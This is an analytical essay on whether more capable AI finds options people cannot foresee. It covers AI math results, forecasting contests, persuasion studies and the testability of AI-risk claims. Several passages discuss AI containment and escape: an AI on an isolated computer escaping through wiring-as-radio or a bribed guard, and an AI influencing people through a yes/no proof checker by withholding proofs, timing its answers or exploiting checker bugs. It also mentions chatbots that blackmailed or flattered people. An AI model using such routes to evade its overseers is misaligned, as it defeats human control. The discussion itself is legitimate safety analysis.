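*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) tested whether AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, as the two disproofs might suggest. It ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many had been resolved. In the six months before December 2026, people and AIs resolved 32 of the top 100, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

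Counting mentions favours famous problems over obscure ones, and a problem can be famous without being especially hard. But the ranking doesn't depend on which problems AI companies publicise. OpenAI's October release has a similar share of counterexamples. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 78 counterexamples among the 372 problems, or 21%. Most of the rest are general proofs.

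These results could mean that mathematics was full of options nobody could have foreseen, or that people had neglected options within their reach. Litt suggests that people neglect options because they fixate on a mistaken belief or a poor approach, or because the solution needs ideas from a field they don't know. He adds that some areas have very few mathematicians, and that AI has greatly increased the attention that problems receive.

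Attention alone can achieve a lot. Quanta Magazine reports that 111 problems on Bloom's website changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, a period when AI was solving few such problems. Some of them had been solved years earlier, but nobody had updated their status.

Neglect is a less convincing explanation for the most famous problems. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, implies precise limits on how irregularly the primes can be spaced. Mathematicians tried to prove it for more than 160 years, and most believed it was true, so a mistaken belief wasn't holding them back. In October an OpenAI model proved a weaker version, which implies that the usual estimate of how many primes are below 10¹⁶ is wrong by at most 10¹⁴, ignoring smaller factors. The full hypothesis reduces this to 10⁸. Alpöge, working with internal Claude models, proved the full hypothesis on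 20 November.

But people can neglect a particular way of proving a famous theorem. According to Leech and colleagues, the October paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer writes that a trick he had often used appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". AI seems to have found many of its results by combining known tools in ways nobody had tried, much as Urania did with mirrors and lasers.

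The two readings are partly compatible, since a proof can use only familiar tools and still be one that nobody had thought to try. They differ on future progress, which should slow once the easier ideas are gone if AI is clearing a backlog of neglected ones, but may not if smarter models keep finding better ideas.

Six months of results can't settle whether smarter agents keep finding better options. OpenAI's model made progress on roughly 9% of about 4,000 problems, using an average of three hours of ordinary computing per problem. The share of the remaining 91% that later models solve in the same time would be good evidence either way. In May, Gowers bet that AI would soon solve problems that people could not dismiss as easier than expected, and the Riemann hypothesis suggests he was right.

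### Forecasting

A proof can settle a mathematical question immediately, but a forecaster has to wait for the event to learn whether a prediction was right, and the information needed to make it may not exist yet. Metaculus, a website where people and programs predict future events, has held two kinds of contest that test how much this matters.

In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and machines. No AI had won before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. The result shows that AI can beat strong human forecasters, but winning one contest with many entrants also takes some luck. It also doesn't quite contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because they were thinking especially of teams.

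The other contest compares the ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. In the latest figures, from Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question from May to August 2026, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but a year before that it had been 20 points.

For yes-or-no questions, the gap is the average of

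100 × ln(p/q),

where p is the probability that the professionals gave to what actually happened, and q is the probability that the bots gave to it. A gap of 20 points means that if the bots gave the true outcome a 50% chance, the professionals typically gave it about 61%. With a gap of 0.26 points, the professionals would have given it 50.13%.

A tie doesn't show whether either team is near the best possible score. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, given everything anyone could know about it. No forecast scores better on average than 70%, and a forecast of 60% loses only about two points per question. If both teams are usually that close, they have little room to improve. But if both are missing the same useful evidence, they could tie while scoring far below the best possible. The best possible score also rises when a forecaster can get new information, for example by commissioning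 a poll.

The trend is inconclusive. If the bots had kept gaining 20 points a year, they should have moved several points ahead between the spring and summer contests. They didn't, which is some evidence that they are levelling off near the human level, as Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would imply. However, the margin of error on the 20-point gap was almost nine points in either direction, so a few points of progress could easily have gone unnoticed. The gap also depends on the questions and the entrants. It was about nine points in late 2024, before widening to 20.

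The scores were therefore clearly rising until early 2026, and it is too soon to say whether they have stopped. A lasting lead for the bots would show that the professionals had not reached the limit of forecasting accuracy. Several more years of ties, despite much better models, would make irreducible error a better explanation. Neither result would be much evidence about forecasting revolutions, because an average over many questions includes too few of them.

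### Persuasion

In May 2025, Philipp Schoenegger, Francesco Salvi and colleagues published the persuasion experiment that most closely matches the sceptics' prediction. About 1,200 people took an online quiz and earned a bonus for correct answers. During the quiz, some chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and others with a person who was paid extra for persuading them. When arguing for wrong answers, human persuaders lowered the quiz takers' accuracy by about 8 percentage points, and Claude lowered it by about 15.

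The quiz takers lost money by believing the AI, so it persuaded them to act against their own interest. But the human persuaders were ordinary participants rather than trained negotiators or salespeople, and the sums were small. The quiz takers also didn't knowingly act against their interest, since they thought the answers might be right. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected that experiments in which people risk little by being persuaded don't show whether AI could talk them into something dangerous.

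The largest experiment measured political opinions instead. In December 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *Science* that they had tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. After talking with a model, participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. A version the researchers had optimised for persuasion moved opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed. At least a third of the effect remained a month later.

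Making the models larger helped only a little. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training added about 1.6 points, so a millionfold increase would add less than 10 points if the trend continued. Additional training aimed at persuasion raised the effect by up to 51%, and telling the model which strategy to use raised it by up to 27%. Two versions of GPT-4o released months apart differed by about 3.5 points, more than a tenfold increase in computing power would add.

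An earlier experiment by Hackenburg's team, also published in 2025, found that model size made even less difference. The team had 24 models write single political messages and showed the messages to nearly 26,000 Americans. The largest models were barely more persuasive than much smaller ones, and their advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic. Almost every recent model can already do both, so there was little left to gain from making models larger.

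Persuasive effects varied more in experiments on real elections. In *Nature*, also in December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues reported that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the estimated effect of television advertisements in earlier elections. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the effect was about 10 points. The difference between countries is larger than the gain Hackenburg's team would expect from a thousand times as much computing power, so the effect depends heavily on the listener and the subject.

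None of these experiments found a strange new way to influence people. In Hackenburg's main experiment, the most effective strategy was to give the listener a lot of information. The model optimised for persuasion also made more mistakes, and about 30% of its factual claims were inaccurate. A person could use the same strategy but couldn't produce relevant claims as quickly. Whether this counts against the prediction depends on whether slowness is one of the minor human weaknesses that Narayanan and Kapoor were willing to set aside.

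All of these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models could be more persuasive than the measured returns to size suggest, because companies have also improved how they train models. But the experiments are good evidence that an increase in a model's general ability doesn't always make it much more persuasive.

### How far the prediction has held

The forecasting half of the prediction has narrowly held so far. AI has caught up with a team of professionals but has not clearly passed it. The persuasion half has failed in at least one low-stakes experiment. It remains largely untested for high-stakes actions, because researchers can't ethically try to persuade thousands of people to give up their savings.

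The essay's broader claim, that AI would far outperform people at only a few real-world cognitive tasks, has held up worst. In mathematics, AI has gone from solving few open problems to resolving famous ones faster than people ever did. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that mathematics is more like chess than like most work, or that solving problems doesn't by itself give AI much power in the world. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they wrote that people drawn to their view by disappointment with GPT-5 may have misunderstood it. By the same reasoning, an impressive model would not refute their view. This is a fair defence of the wider view, but it doesn't save the claim about cognitive tasks unless mathematics counts as one of the few exceptions.

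The differences between the three domains fit the earlier argument that testing ideas can be the bottleneck. In mathematics, an AI can try many ideas and discard the ones that fail without needing anything from the outside world. A forecaster gets one answer per event, sometimes after months. Someone optimising a persuasive chatbot needs thousands of conversations to tell a good method from a slightly worse one.

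The largest measured gains came in mathematics, the domain with the most tightly closed rules, although Yudkowsky ranks open domains as the richest. But the forecasting and persuasion tests were also more closed than real life. The forecasting bots could state probabilities but could not influence the events, and the persuaders could only exchange text with a stranger for a few minutes. The persuasion experiments measured how much better AI was at making an argument, and left out most of the other ways a political campaign can win votes, such as choosing whom to approach, returning to them for months, offering them something they want and changing what their friends think.

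## Whether the claim can be tested

If forecasting bots never outperform professionals, a defender of rich domains can say that the bots would have won if they had been free to influence the events. If bots with that freedom also fail, the defender can say that the next model might find an option they missed. Critics say that with replies like these, no result could count against the claim.

Suppose engineers keep an AI on an isolated computer. They shield the room in case the AI could use the wiring as a radio, and they remove the guards in case it could bribe one. After each fix, a worried colleague says there will be another way out that nobody can imagine. The colleague can say this whether or not another way out exists, so the engineers learn nothing from hearing it. If experts inspect the room and find no way out, the colleague can say that the experts couldn't have imagined it. If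 the AI stays put for ten years, the colleague can say that it wasn't smart enough yet or that it is waiting.

A claim that fits every possible observation gets no support from any of them. So if the colleague would have been just as confident without the examples of side channels and the evolved radio, they can't cite those examples as evidence.

The claim's wording also makes it harder to test. Arbital's version, which the Alignment Forum carries as *real is rich*, covers problems that occupy rich domains "or could occupy rich domains so far as we know". Because the second half depends on what people know, refuting it for a particular domain requires proving that the domain is poor. People can do this for tic-tac-toe on paper, but a few exceptions don't refute a claim about "almost all" domains.

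### Who makes the charge

One reader of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* complained on an online forum that it lists many routes to superintelligence and to extinction but has no single line of argument. The reader said that whenever someone rules out one route, another appears, and compared this to cutting heads off a hydra. The worried colleague's reply has the same structure.

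Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that the claims in Yudkowsky and Soares's book can't be tested. They mainly dispute the claim that AIs trained by current methods will have alien motives. Yudkowsky and Soares cite chatbots that blackmailed, cheated or flattered people, and Barnett and colleagues reply that these are all human behaviours. Whether an AI has human motives has little to do with how many good strategies a domain contains, so this part of the essay doesn't apply to the claim about rich domains.

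Barnett and colleagues' complaint about missing predictions does apply here. They want the theory to make testable predictions about systems that come before superintelligence, though they don't ask for direct evidence from a superintelligence itself. If smarter agents find options that people missed, today's agents should already find some. They also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of explaining results only after the fact. This is a risk with rich domains too, because once an AI has won in a surprising way, it is easy to say that the domain was rich all along.

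Another of their examples is a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office. The colleague could be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should think this likely without specific evidence. Similarly, the mere possibility of an unknown way out of the locked room doesn't make it likely that one exists.

A reader replied to Barnett and colleagues that some dangerous behaviours may not appear until AIs are very capable, so people have to rely on logical arguments. This is plausible for deception, since a deceptive AI has a reason to behave well until it can succeed, but less plausible for rich domains. Search programs with no knowledge of electronics produced unintended radios, so surprises don't begin with superintelligence, although the most valuable ones might.

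Yudkowsky answers demands for earlier predictions by saying that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the steps towards it. This is sometimes true. Nobody can say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is about one in 10¹⁸. But physicists know the half-life because they have watched many similar atoms decay. An astronomer who predicts that an asteroid will hit the Earth can also say where it should appear in the sky next month. Confidence about an endpoint usually comes from a theory people have already tested on something else.

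Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016) is the text of a talk by the web developer Maciej Cegłowski, who called the fear of superintelligence "Religion 2.0". In his view, believers imagine building a being with all the attributes of God, feel that they must act at once, and need money. He also compared AI risk to string theory, because nobody could test it experimentally with the technology of the time. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) took up his comparison with religion that June, a month after an AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture.

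MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) conceded that the difficulty of testing predictions about advanced AI is "a huge problem". But it pointed out that medicine and religion both promise to heal the sick, and that people can tell them apart only by looking at the arguments and the results. It added that a sceptic could have dismissed the agricultural scientist Norman Borlaug if he had predicted he would save a billion lives, because almost nobody else had ever saved that many.

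Cegłowski also offered evidence against the power of intelligence. He argued that Stephen Hawking could not have talked his cat into a carrier, and that Australian soldiers with machine guns failed to defeat the emus in the 1930s. If these examples count against the claim, it is at least partly testable. MIRI answered that an AI could hire someone to catch the cat, and that people who once fought rats with clubs now use traps, poison and birth control. People can check these specific options, but they can't check an appeal to something unimaginable.

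According to MIRI, a useful argument is more likely to work if its conclusion is true than if it is false. By this standard, "there will be another way that nobody can imagine" is a poor argument because it works equally well in both cases.

### The burden of proof

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some observation could refute it. One black swan refutes "all swans are white", but no number of white swans refutes "at least one swan is not white". The mathematician Olle Häggström objects to people who use this asymmetry to put the whole burden of proof on their opponents.

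Häggström argued with two colleagues in Gothenburg about whether people could build a superintelligence by 2100. The colleagues treated superintelligent designs like black swans and dismissed any evidence short of a working example as "mere logical possibility". Häggström replied that someone on the other side could just as well demand proof of an unavoidable obstacle, and assume until then that people will succeed. He defends neither position and thinks both hypotheses should start on an equal footing.

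The same reversal works for rich domains. If a sceptic asks to see the better strategy, a believer can ask for proof that there isn't one. Sceptics can also protect their view from refutation by saying that any option an AI finds was merely neglected, and that people would have found it anyway. Häggström is right that neither side should win by default. His reply answers a bad argument against rich domains, but gives no reason to think that any particular domain is rich.

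Sometimes people can meet the heavier burden. Before the first atomic bomb test, physicists checked whether the explosion could set fire to the atmosphere. Cegłowski notes that they trusted their answer because they understood the laws governing nuclear reactions fairly well. Physicists later published similar arguments that CERN's particle collider would not create a black hole that destroyed the Earth. Nobody has a comparable argument about what a superintelligence with Internet access could do.

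### Aircraft faults and branching scenarios

Another reply to the hydra complaint compares AI risk with aircraft safety. An aeroplane can fail in many ways, so preventing one fault may leave others, but nobody concludes from this that safety engineering is an empty theory.

This is a good reply to the complaint that a long list of dangers is unscientific in itself. But engineers can also count crashes. If a million similar flights pass without a crash, the crash rate is probably below three per million, because at that rate there would be only a 5% chance of a million safe flights. So the belief that more faults remain becomes less worrying as safe flights accumulate.

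Test results are harder to extrapolate for an AI than for an aeroplane. The next million flights will be much like the last million, but a smarter agent may be quite unlike the one that engineers tested. It may also look for ways around their fixes, which a faulty wing can't do. Tests can also be too dangerous to run. MIRI compares sandcastles, which can be tested with almost no risk, with aeroplanes, whose test pilots can die. It treats threats to human survival as the extreme case, where people have to rely more on argument.

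The hydra complaint also assumes that evidence either refutes a theory or leaves it untouched. If there are ten independent routes to a disaster, each with a 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If engineers block five of them, it falls to about 23%. Each blocked route should make people less worried, even though no single one settles the matter. The total would stay at 40% only if new routes with the same combined probability replaced the blocked ones. The reader who complained about Bostrom's book accepted that its branching scenarios make sense if people treat evidence this way.

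An entry for "routes nobody has thought of" is harder to deal with because engineers can't block those routes. They can still give the entry a probability and update it as they learn how often people overlook things.

### Evidence that nobody can safely publish

Critics often ask for a concrete example of an option that would let an AI defeat humanity. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) describes three "persuasion paradoxes" to explain why a good answer may be impossible, whether or not the danger is real.

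The claim is hard to test partly because the most convincing evidence of a catastrophic option would be the option itself. Working instructions for a cheap antimatter bomb would prove that such instructions exist, but publishing them would create the danger. Anyone who knows part of such a method should keep quiet about it. The public arguments therefore stay vague, and critics dismiss them for that reason.

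A strong enough argument may prevent the disaster it predicts. If someone around 1940 had convinced the world that nuclear weapons would ignite the atmosphere, governments would have been much less likely to build them. So when a predicted disaster never happens, that is not always evidence that the warning was wrong.

No route to disaster that people can describe in detail requires superhuman intelligence. Nobody can give a critic an example of an option that no person could think of.

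Nielsen points out that these paradoxes obstruct arguments on both sides. They make the lack of a published example weaker evidence against catastrophic options than it seems, but they don't make it evidence for such options.

The paradoxes also don't apply to a lot of the evidence. Most valuable options are not catastrophic, and researchers can safely publish a better detector or a new proof. They can sometimes demonstrate even a dangerous option in private. For example, a security researcher can read one of a company's secret files to convince the company that an attack works, without publishing the method.

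The problem of describing a superhuman strategy applies only before an AI has found one. Afterwards, people may be able to describe and check it even though they failed to find it themselves, as happened with the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. A record of what AIs have already found therefore avoids this problem.

### Predictions that could fail

The statement "Some option exists that nobody can imagine" specifies no domain, agent or date, so an AI could confirm it by finding such an option but couldn't refute it by finding nothing. In 2007, for example, the organisation now called MIRI listed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis among the things greater intelligence might achieve. A mathematician working with AI models proved it in November 2026, but years of failure would not have shown that the statement was false.

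The claim that a player cannot foresee every move of a stronger opponent doesn't need a test, because it follows from logic alone. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy treats cognitive uncontainability as another name for the unpredictability of AI, which he counts as an impossibility result. Claims about how much the stronger player gains do need evidence, because they don't follow from logic alone.

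Experts could test the prediction that a stronger agent will win by moves people did not foresee. Before a contest, they would write down every strategy they think might work and seal the list. The prediction fails if the agent loses or if it wins with a strategy on the list. It must include winning because, as Yudkowsky noted, an agent can be unpredictable but less competent than people. AISI could have run this test on its hardest network by asking the builders to list every way into it before the models started.

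The choice of experts also matters, because the definition in *rich domain* is relative to our own intelligence and a list written by novices would be easy to beat.

Arbital suggests a further test. As people become more confident in a chess program's strength, they should become surer that it will win but less sure of its next move. Researchers could ask amateurs to predict both the winner and the next move for a series of increasingly strong programs. They would have to consider the two answers together, because very weak players' moves are also hard to predict.

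Someone could also predict that surprises will continue at a certain rate, such as an average of at least five a year in some field. If the surprises are independent, the chance of a year with none is at most e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%. Such a year would be strong evidence against the prediction.

The expected rate has to account for how much people search. In blind search, each doubling of the number of options tried produces about 0.7 new records on average, whatever the distribution of values. An agent that tries 1,000 options a year should therefore expect about 0.7 records in its second year but only 0.1 in its tenth. This slowdown would not show that the domain is poor, so it is better to predict surprises per doubling of search than per year. Researchers would also have to report searches that found nothing, which the published collection of evolutionary surprises left out.

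Both of these predictions could come true in a domain with low returns to intelligence, because a surprising option may be worth very little. The prediction that gains will not level off in a named domain bears most directly on returns. To be testable, it needs a score, an amount and a date. For example, someone might predict that the best bots will beat Metaculus's professionals by at least ten points per question by the end of 2028. Another tie would refute this, but not the claim that the bots will pull ahead eventually.

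### How failed searches should change beliefs

How much a failed search should count depends on whether it would have succeeded if there had been something to find. Nielsen discusses Ice-9, a fictional form of ice in a Kurt Vonnegut novel that stays solid at room temperature and freezes any water it touches. Some people argue that if Ice-9 were possible, it would already have formed by chance in the oceans. Nielsen replies that its absence makes an accident unlikely, but is very weak evidence about whether someone could design it. Even a fairly simple arrangement of molecules might never occur by chance.

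The engineers with the isolated computer can use the same reasoning. Suppose they ask a trustworthy AI to look for ways out that are not on their list. They consider three possibilities: there is no unlisted way out, there is one that this AI could find, or there is one that it could not find. If there is nothing the AI can find, each search still has a 2% chance of a false alarm. All the numbers in this example are invented.

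| | No unlisted way out | One this AI could find | One beyond this AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief at the start | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Chance that a search reports a way out | 2% | 30% | 2% |
| Belief after one failed search | 45% | 32% | 23% |
| Belief after five | 59% | 11% | 30% |
| Belief after ten | 65% | 2% | 33% |

To update their beliefs, the engineers multiply the starting probability of each possibility by the chance that a search would fail if it were true, then scale the results so they add up to 100%. For the first search, the products are 0.4 × 0.98, 0.4 × 0.7 and 0.2 × 0.98.

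The engineers' total belief in an unlisted way out starts at 60% and falls to 55% after one failed search and 35% after ten. If the first search had reported a way out instead, their belief would have risen to 94%. The possible rise and fall have to balance, given that the engineers expect a report 13% of the time and a failure 87% of the time. The average of 94% and 55%, weighted by those chances, is 60%. Anyone who would become more confident after a discovery must therefore become less confident after a failure, though the drop can be small if discoveries are rare.

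The calculation treats the searches as independent. An AI with a blind spot may miss the same thing every time, as KataGo did with the ring of stones. If all ten searches always succeeded or failed together, ten failures would be no more evidence than one, and the total would stay at 55%.

Even with independent searches, the total can never fall below a third, however often this AI fails. Failure is just as likely if the way out is beyond the AI as if there is none, so the engineers cannot use this AI to test the part of the worried colleague's claim that concerns a way out beyond its reach.

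A more capable AI can test more of the claim. Suppose it had a 30% chance per search of finding either kind of way out. If it also failed ten times, the total probability that a way out exists would fall to about 2%.

The colleague might answer that there is a way out beyond the second AI as well. That is legitimate if they set aside part of their original 20% for it, in which case the total would fall less. But they have to state that share before the searches begin. If they add a new possibility after every failure and restore their confidence to 60%, the critics are right.

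## How to tell a rich domain from a poor one

The engineers with the isolated computer had to make up their starting probabilities. They could choose better ones by first working out how rich a domain the computer and its surroundings form. Based on the definition, they could ask whether people can search the options and whether people can rule anything out. To judge the returns to intelligence, they also need to know whether further search still finds better options.

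### Questions to ask, and how the answers can mislead

If people can list the options, they may be able to check them all, as in tic-tac-toe. But a long list doesn't imply that greater intelligence helps much. A lottery that draws six numbers from 49 has 13,983,816 possible tickets, and each is equally likely to win. A smarter player can gain only a little, by avoiding popular numbers and so sharing the jackpot with fewer people. A list can also be less complete than it looks, because people can write down only the options they have thought of.

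It also matters whether the stated rules cover everything that affects the outcome. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) mentions a thief who stole $31 million from the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum in July 2017. The protocol had a formal proof of security, but the thief exploited a flaw in its implementation. But an effect that the rules leave out may be useless, like a pebble's gravitational pull on the Moon.

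A proved bound close to what people already achieve is the best evidence that little is left to gain. People can misread such a bound if they forget its assumptions. For example, the bound on sorting speed applies only to algorithms that sort by comparing items. A bound far from what people achieve is weak evidence about whether much is left to gain.

Another sign of a rich domain is that people keep breaking records as they search harder. However, even blind search keeps producing records as effort doubles, so the size of the improvements matters more than their number. Records may also stop because the searcher has run out of ideas, even though better options remain. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, had seven AI models look for flaws in 12 parts of the core of Windows, with a budget of 3 million tokens for each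 part. Grok 4.7 found 18 flaws in the first third of its budget, six in the second and one in the last. Someone who saw only Grok's results would have concluded that few flaws were left, but GPT-6 Sol found 51, then 22, then 43.

New kinds of solution are stronger evidence of a rich domain than new records of a familiar kind, because each new kind can open up many further options. In a letter to the security mailing list Bugtraq, Cramer (2004) pointed out that discoveries often cluster after people find a new class of flaw. For example, reports of cross-site scripting, in which an attacker makes a website run malicious code in its visitors' browsers, had risen sharply over the previous two years. But a long gap between new kinds is weak evidence that none are left, since the processor flaw Spectre went unnoticed for more than 20 years. People can also make almost any find look like a new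 kind by defining the kinds narrowly enough.

### The Good–Turing estimate

Statisticians have a way to estimate how likely the next find is to be new. Sampson, in *Good–Turing Frequency Estimation*, introduces it with a person who logs the first thousand birds in their garden and sees 30 species. A nightingale might visit occasionally without being among the thousand, so it would be a mistake to give every unseen species a probability of zero. The estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses the species that appeared exactly once:

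chance that the next find is new ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / (total number of finds).

Suppose a software company receives 1,000 reports of flaws, and 300 describe flaws that nobody else reported. The chance that the next report describes a new flaw is about 300/1,000, or 0.30.

*Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator* (Hsu, 2025) gives a simple reason why this works. If a report describes a flaw that none of the other 999 mention, it would have been new to someone who had read only those 999. This is true of 300 of the 1,000 reports, so the next report to arrive should have about a 30% chance of describing a new flaw.

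The figure of 0.30 is a chance per report, so it doesn't show how many flaws remain. The company might have a few hundred flaws left, each fairly easy to find, or a hundred thousand that are each very hard to find. A small sample can also make a limited supply look unlimited. *Statistical estimation for Large Numbers of Rare Events* gives an example in which a computer draws 100 numbers at random from 1,000 possibilities. In five trials, between 84 and 96 of the numbers appeared exactly once, which suggests that the next draw has about a 90% chance of being new. That estimate is correct, but it doesn't imply that the supply is unlimited.

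The method assumes that reports are independent and that each flaw's chance of being reported stays the same. Software companies break the second assumption when they fix a flaw after the first report, because nobody can then report it again. As a result, more flaws are reported only once. False alarms can also add to the one-off reports, since two people are less likely to make the same mistake than to find the same real flaw.

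### What the estimate leaves out

Böhme applied the method to a fuzzer, a program that looks for flaws by feeding another program huge numbers of altered inputs. The target was a widely used library for reading images, and each "species" was a different path through its code. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the fuzzer had followed 447 paths exactly once, so the chance that the next input would reveal a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, that chance was below one in a million, and the fuzzer had found an estimated 98% of the paths it could reach but had caused no crashes.

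This justified stopping that fuzzer, but it was weak evidence that the library had no flaws. Böhme notes that the statistical claims hold only for inputs the fuzzer can generate from its starting files. A path that requires any other input can't appear in the sample, however long the fuzzer runs, so it doesn't affect the estimate.

A different searcher may reach such paths easily. Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* describes a system combining language models with the fuzzer Jazzer, which exploited 35 of the 46 flaws that Jazzer missed on its own. Google (2024) reported finding a flaw that had probably been present for two decades and that the existing human-written tests could not have revealed. The Good–Turing estimate therefore measures what current searchers are likely to find next. It can show that a domain still holds options within their reach, but a low estimate can't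 rule out that a smarter searcher would find more.

### How often searchers find the same flaw

Another clue is how often independent searchers find the same thing. Ablon's 2017 RAND study, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, examined 207 exploits, or working methods of attack, that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016. Other people typically found and disclosed 5.7% of the group's secret flaws within a year. The figure was 0.87% within 90 days and 40% over the whole 14 years. On average, a flaw and its exploit lasted 6.9 years before becoming public.

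RAND could compare the group's collection only with public disclosures. It couldn't count flaws that an intelligence agency had also found but kept secret, so the true overlap was probably higher. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined more than 2,600 flaws and found that 12.7% had more than one independent discoverer. The share was 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android.

Overlap can help to estimate how many flaws exist in total. Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, borrows a method that biologists use to count frogs in a pond. If one search finds n₁ flaws, another finds n₂, and m of them are the same, the estimated total is

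N = n₁n₂/m.

If two teams find 40 flaws each and 20 flaws appear on both lists, the estimated total is 80. If only two appear on both, it is 800. The formula assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find, but in practice both teams tend to find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

High overlap can therefore mean that few flaws are left, or that the searchers are alike. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a data transfer program with billions of installations, links duplicate reports to several people running the same tools. Ten people who use the same AI model may all inspect the software in much the same way.

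Low overlap is also ambiguous, because it may mean either that flaws are dense (very numerous) or that they are hard to find, as Ablon notes. One way to tell is to fix the known flaws and repeat the search with the same effort. If people find 78 flaws the first time and 57 the second, the supply is shrinking noticeably, and by Geer's method there were about 290 at the start. If they find 78 again, flaws are probably dense. Whether finding flaws eventually depletes them is an open question, according to the survey *SoK* (2026).

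AI models often find different flaws even in the same code. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a test by the security company Echo in which three models found 121 distinct potential flaws. Of these, 100 were found by only one model, 20 by two, and one by all three. That makes 143 finds, so the Good–Turing estimate is 100/143, or about 0.70.

In the Windows experiment, 110 of the models' finds still worked on a version of Windows nine months newer. They came from 70 different flaws, 54 of which had only one finder. The Good–Turing estimate is therefore 54/110, or 0.49. This is probably too high, because flaws that many people can find are more likely to have been reported to Microsoft and fixed in those nine months, which removes them from the count. The models also found only 58 of 228 flaws that Microsoft fixed during that period.

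For 77 of the 110 finds in this experiment, another model had already inspected the faulty piece of code without reporting a flaw there, so the low overlap didn't come mainly from the models looking in different places. In a smaller test, *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026), GPT-5.5 rediscovered three of six known flaws, Claude Opus 4.7 found one, and Kimi K2 found none. So the number of options a domain seems to hold depends heavily on the agent searching it.

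The measured overlap also depends on the method. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compared a fuzzer with an AI system that both look for flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. In six months the AI found 45 vulnerabilities and the fuzzer found 37, with a 25% overlap in the bugs they reported. But when Google tested whether each tool could have found the other's bugs, it estimated the overlap at about 60%. The overlap in reported bugs can be lower because, in everyday use, developers may fix a bug before the second tool can find it.

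How much a smarter searcher gains depends on what it needs the flaws for, not just on how dense they are. Even if flaws are dense, an attacker who needs only one way into a network gains little from knowing a thousand, and a defender gains little from fixing one flaw if thousands of equally good ones remain.

### Where a domain ends

All these answers depend on where people draw the domain's boundary. The formal game of tic-tac-toe is poor, but a domain that also includes the computer playing it or the human opponent may be rich.

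Someone who wants to rely on a domain being poor should write down what the agent can send out, what equipment it runs on, who acts on its output and what counts as success, then check whether the rules cover all of this. If the agent turns out to have an option outside what they described, they drew the boundary in the wrong place, though their conclusion about the smaller domain may still be correct.

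Any domain becomes rich if you draw its boundary widely enough, so the wider domain is relevant only if the agent can act in it and would gain by doing so. A parent playing tic-tac-toe with a child could easily cheat or offer a bribe, but neither would help if the parent just wants them both to have fun.

### Whether a yes-or-no answer is narrow enough

Designers can try to make a domain poor by restricting what the agent can send out. Suppose people give an AI 100 mathematical statements to try to prove formally. A separate program checks each proof, deletes it, and shows people only "proved" or "not proved". If the checker works, the AI can't convince anyone of a false theorem. It can only withhold proofs it has found. If it has found 60, it can choose from 2^60 patterns of answers, more than a billion billion, but most of these are useless for influencing anyone.

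The patterns matter more if people base important decisions on them. For example, if engineers build whichever of two reactor designs has a safety proof, the AI can choose the design by withholding the other proof. The time it takes to answer could also carry a message, unless the program releases all the results at a fixed time. The AI might also find a bug in the checker, as people have in several widely used ones, or exploit the hardware it runs on.

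So a yes-or-no output makes the domain much poorer in practice, provided that people choose the statements and the checker and hardware can withstand attack. A smarter AI may still prove 80 of the statements instead of 60, and one of the extra 20 could be very valuable. The restriction limits how the AI can affect people, but they could still gain a lot from its answers.

### Four domains compared

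The table applies the questions to four domains, drawing the boundary around the task itself.

| Question | Tic-tac-toe on paper | Checking a formal proof | Drug design | Political prediction 20 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can people list the options? | Yes | Yes: accept or reject | No | Often the answers, but not the ways to reach them |
| Do the stated rules cover everything? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
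| Is there a proved bound near current performance? | Yes, a draw | Yes, no errors | Only for a few diseases | No |
| Do people still break records? | No | Only for speed | Yes, at a rising cost | Too few results to tell |
| Do new kinds of solution appear? | No | Only for speed | Yes | Yes, but their value is unclear |

Tic-tac-toe is a poor domain because a computer can list all 255,168 possible games in well under a second. Proof checking is also poor, even though the input can be any length, because a correct checker needs only to apply fixed rules to each step, and a smarter one couldn't give more accurate verdicts. Finding proofs is a rich domain, in which a smarter agent can gain a great deal, as recent results in mathematics show.

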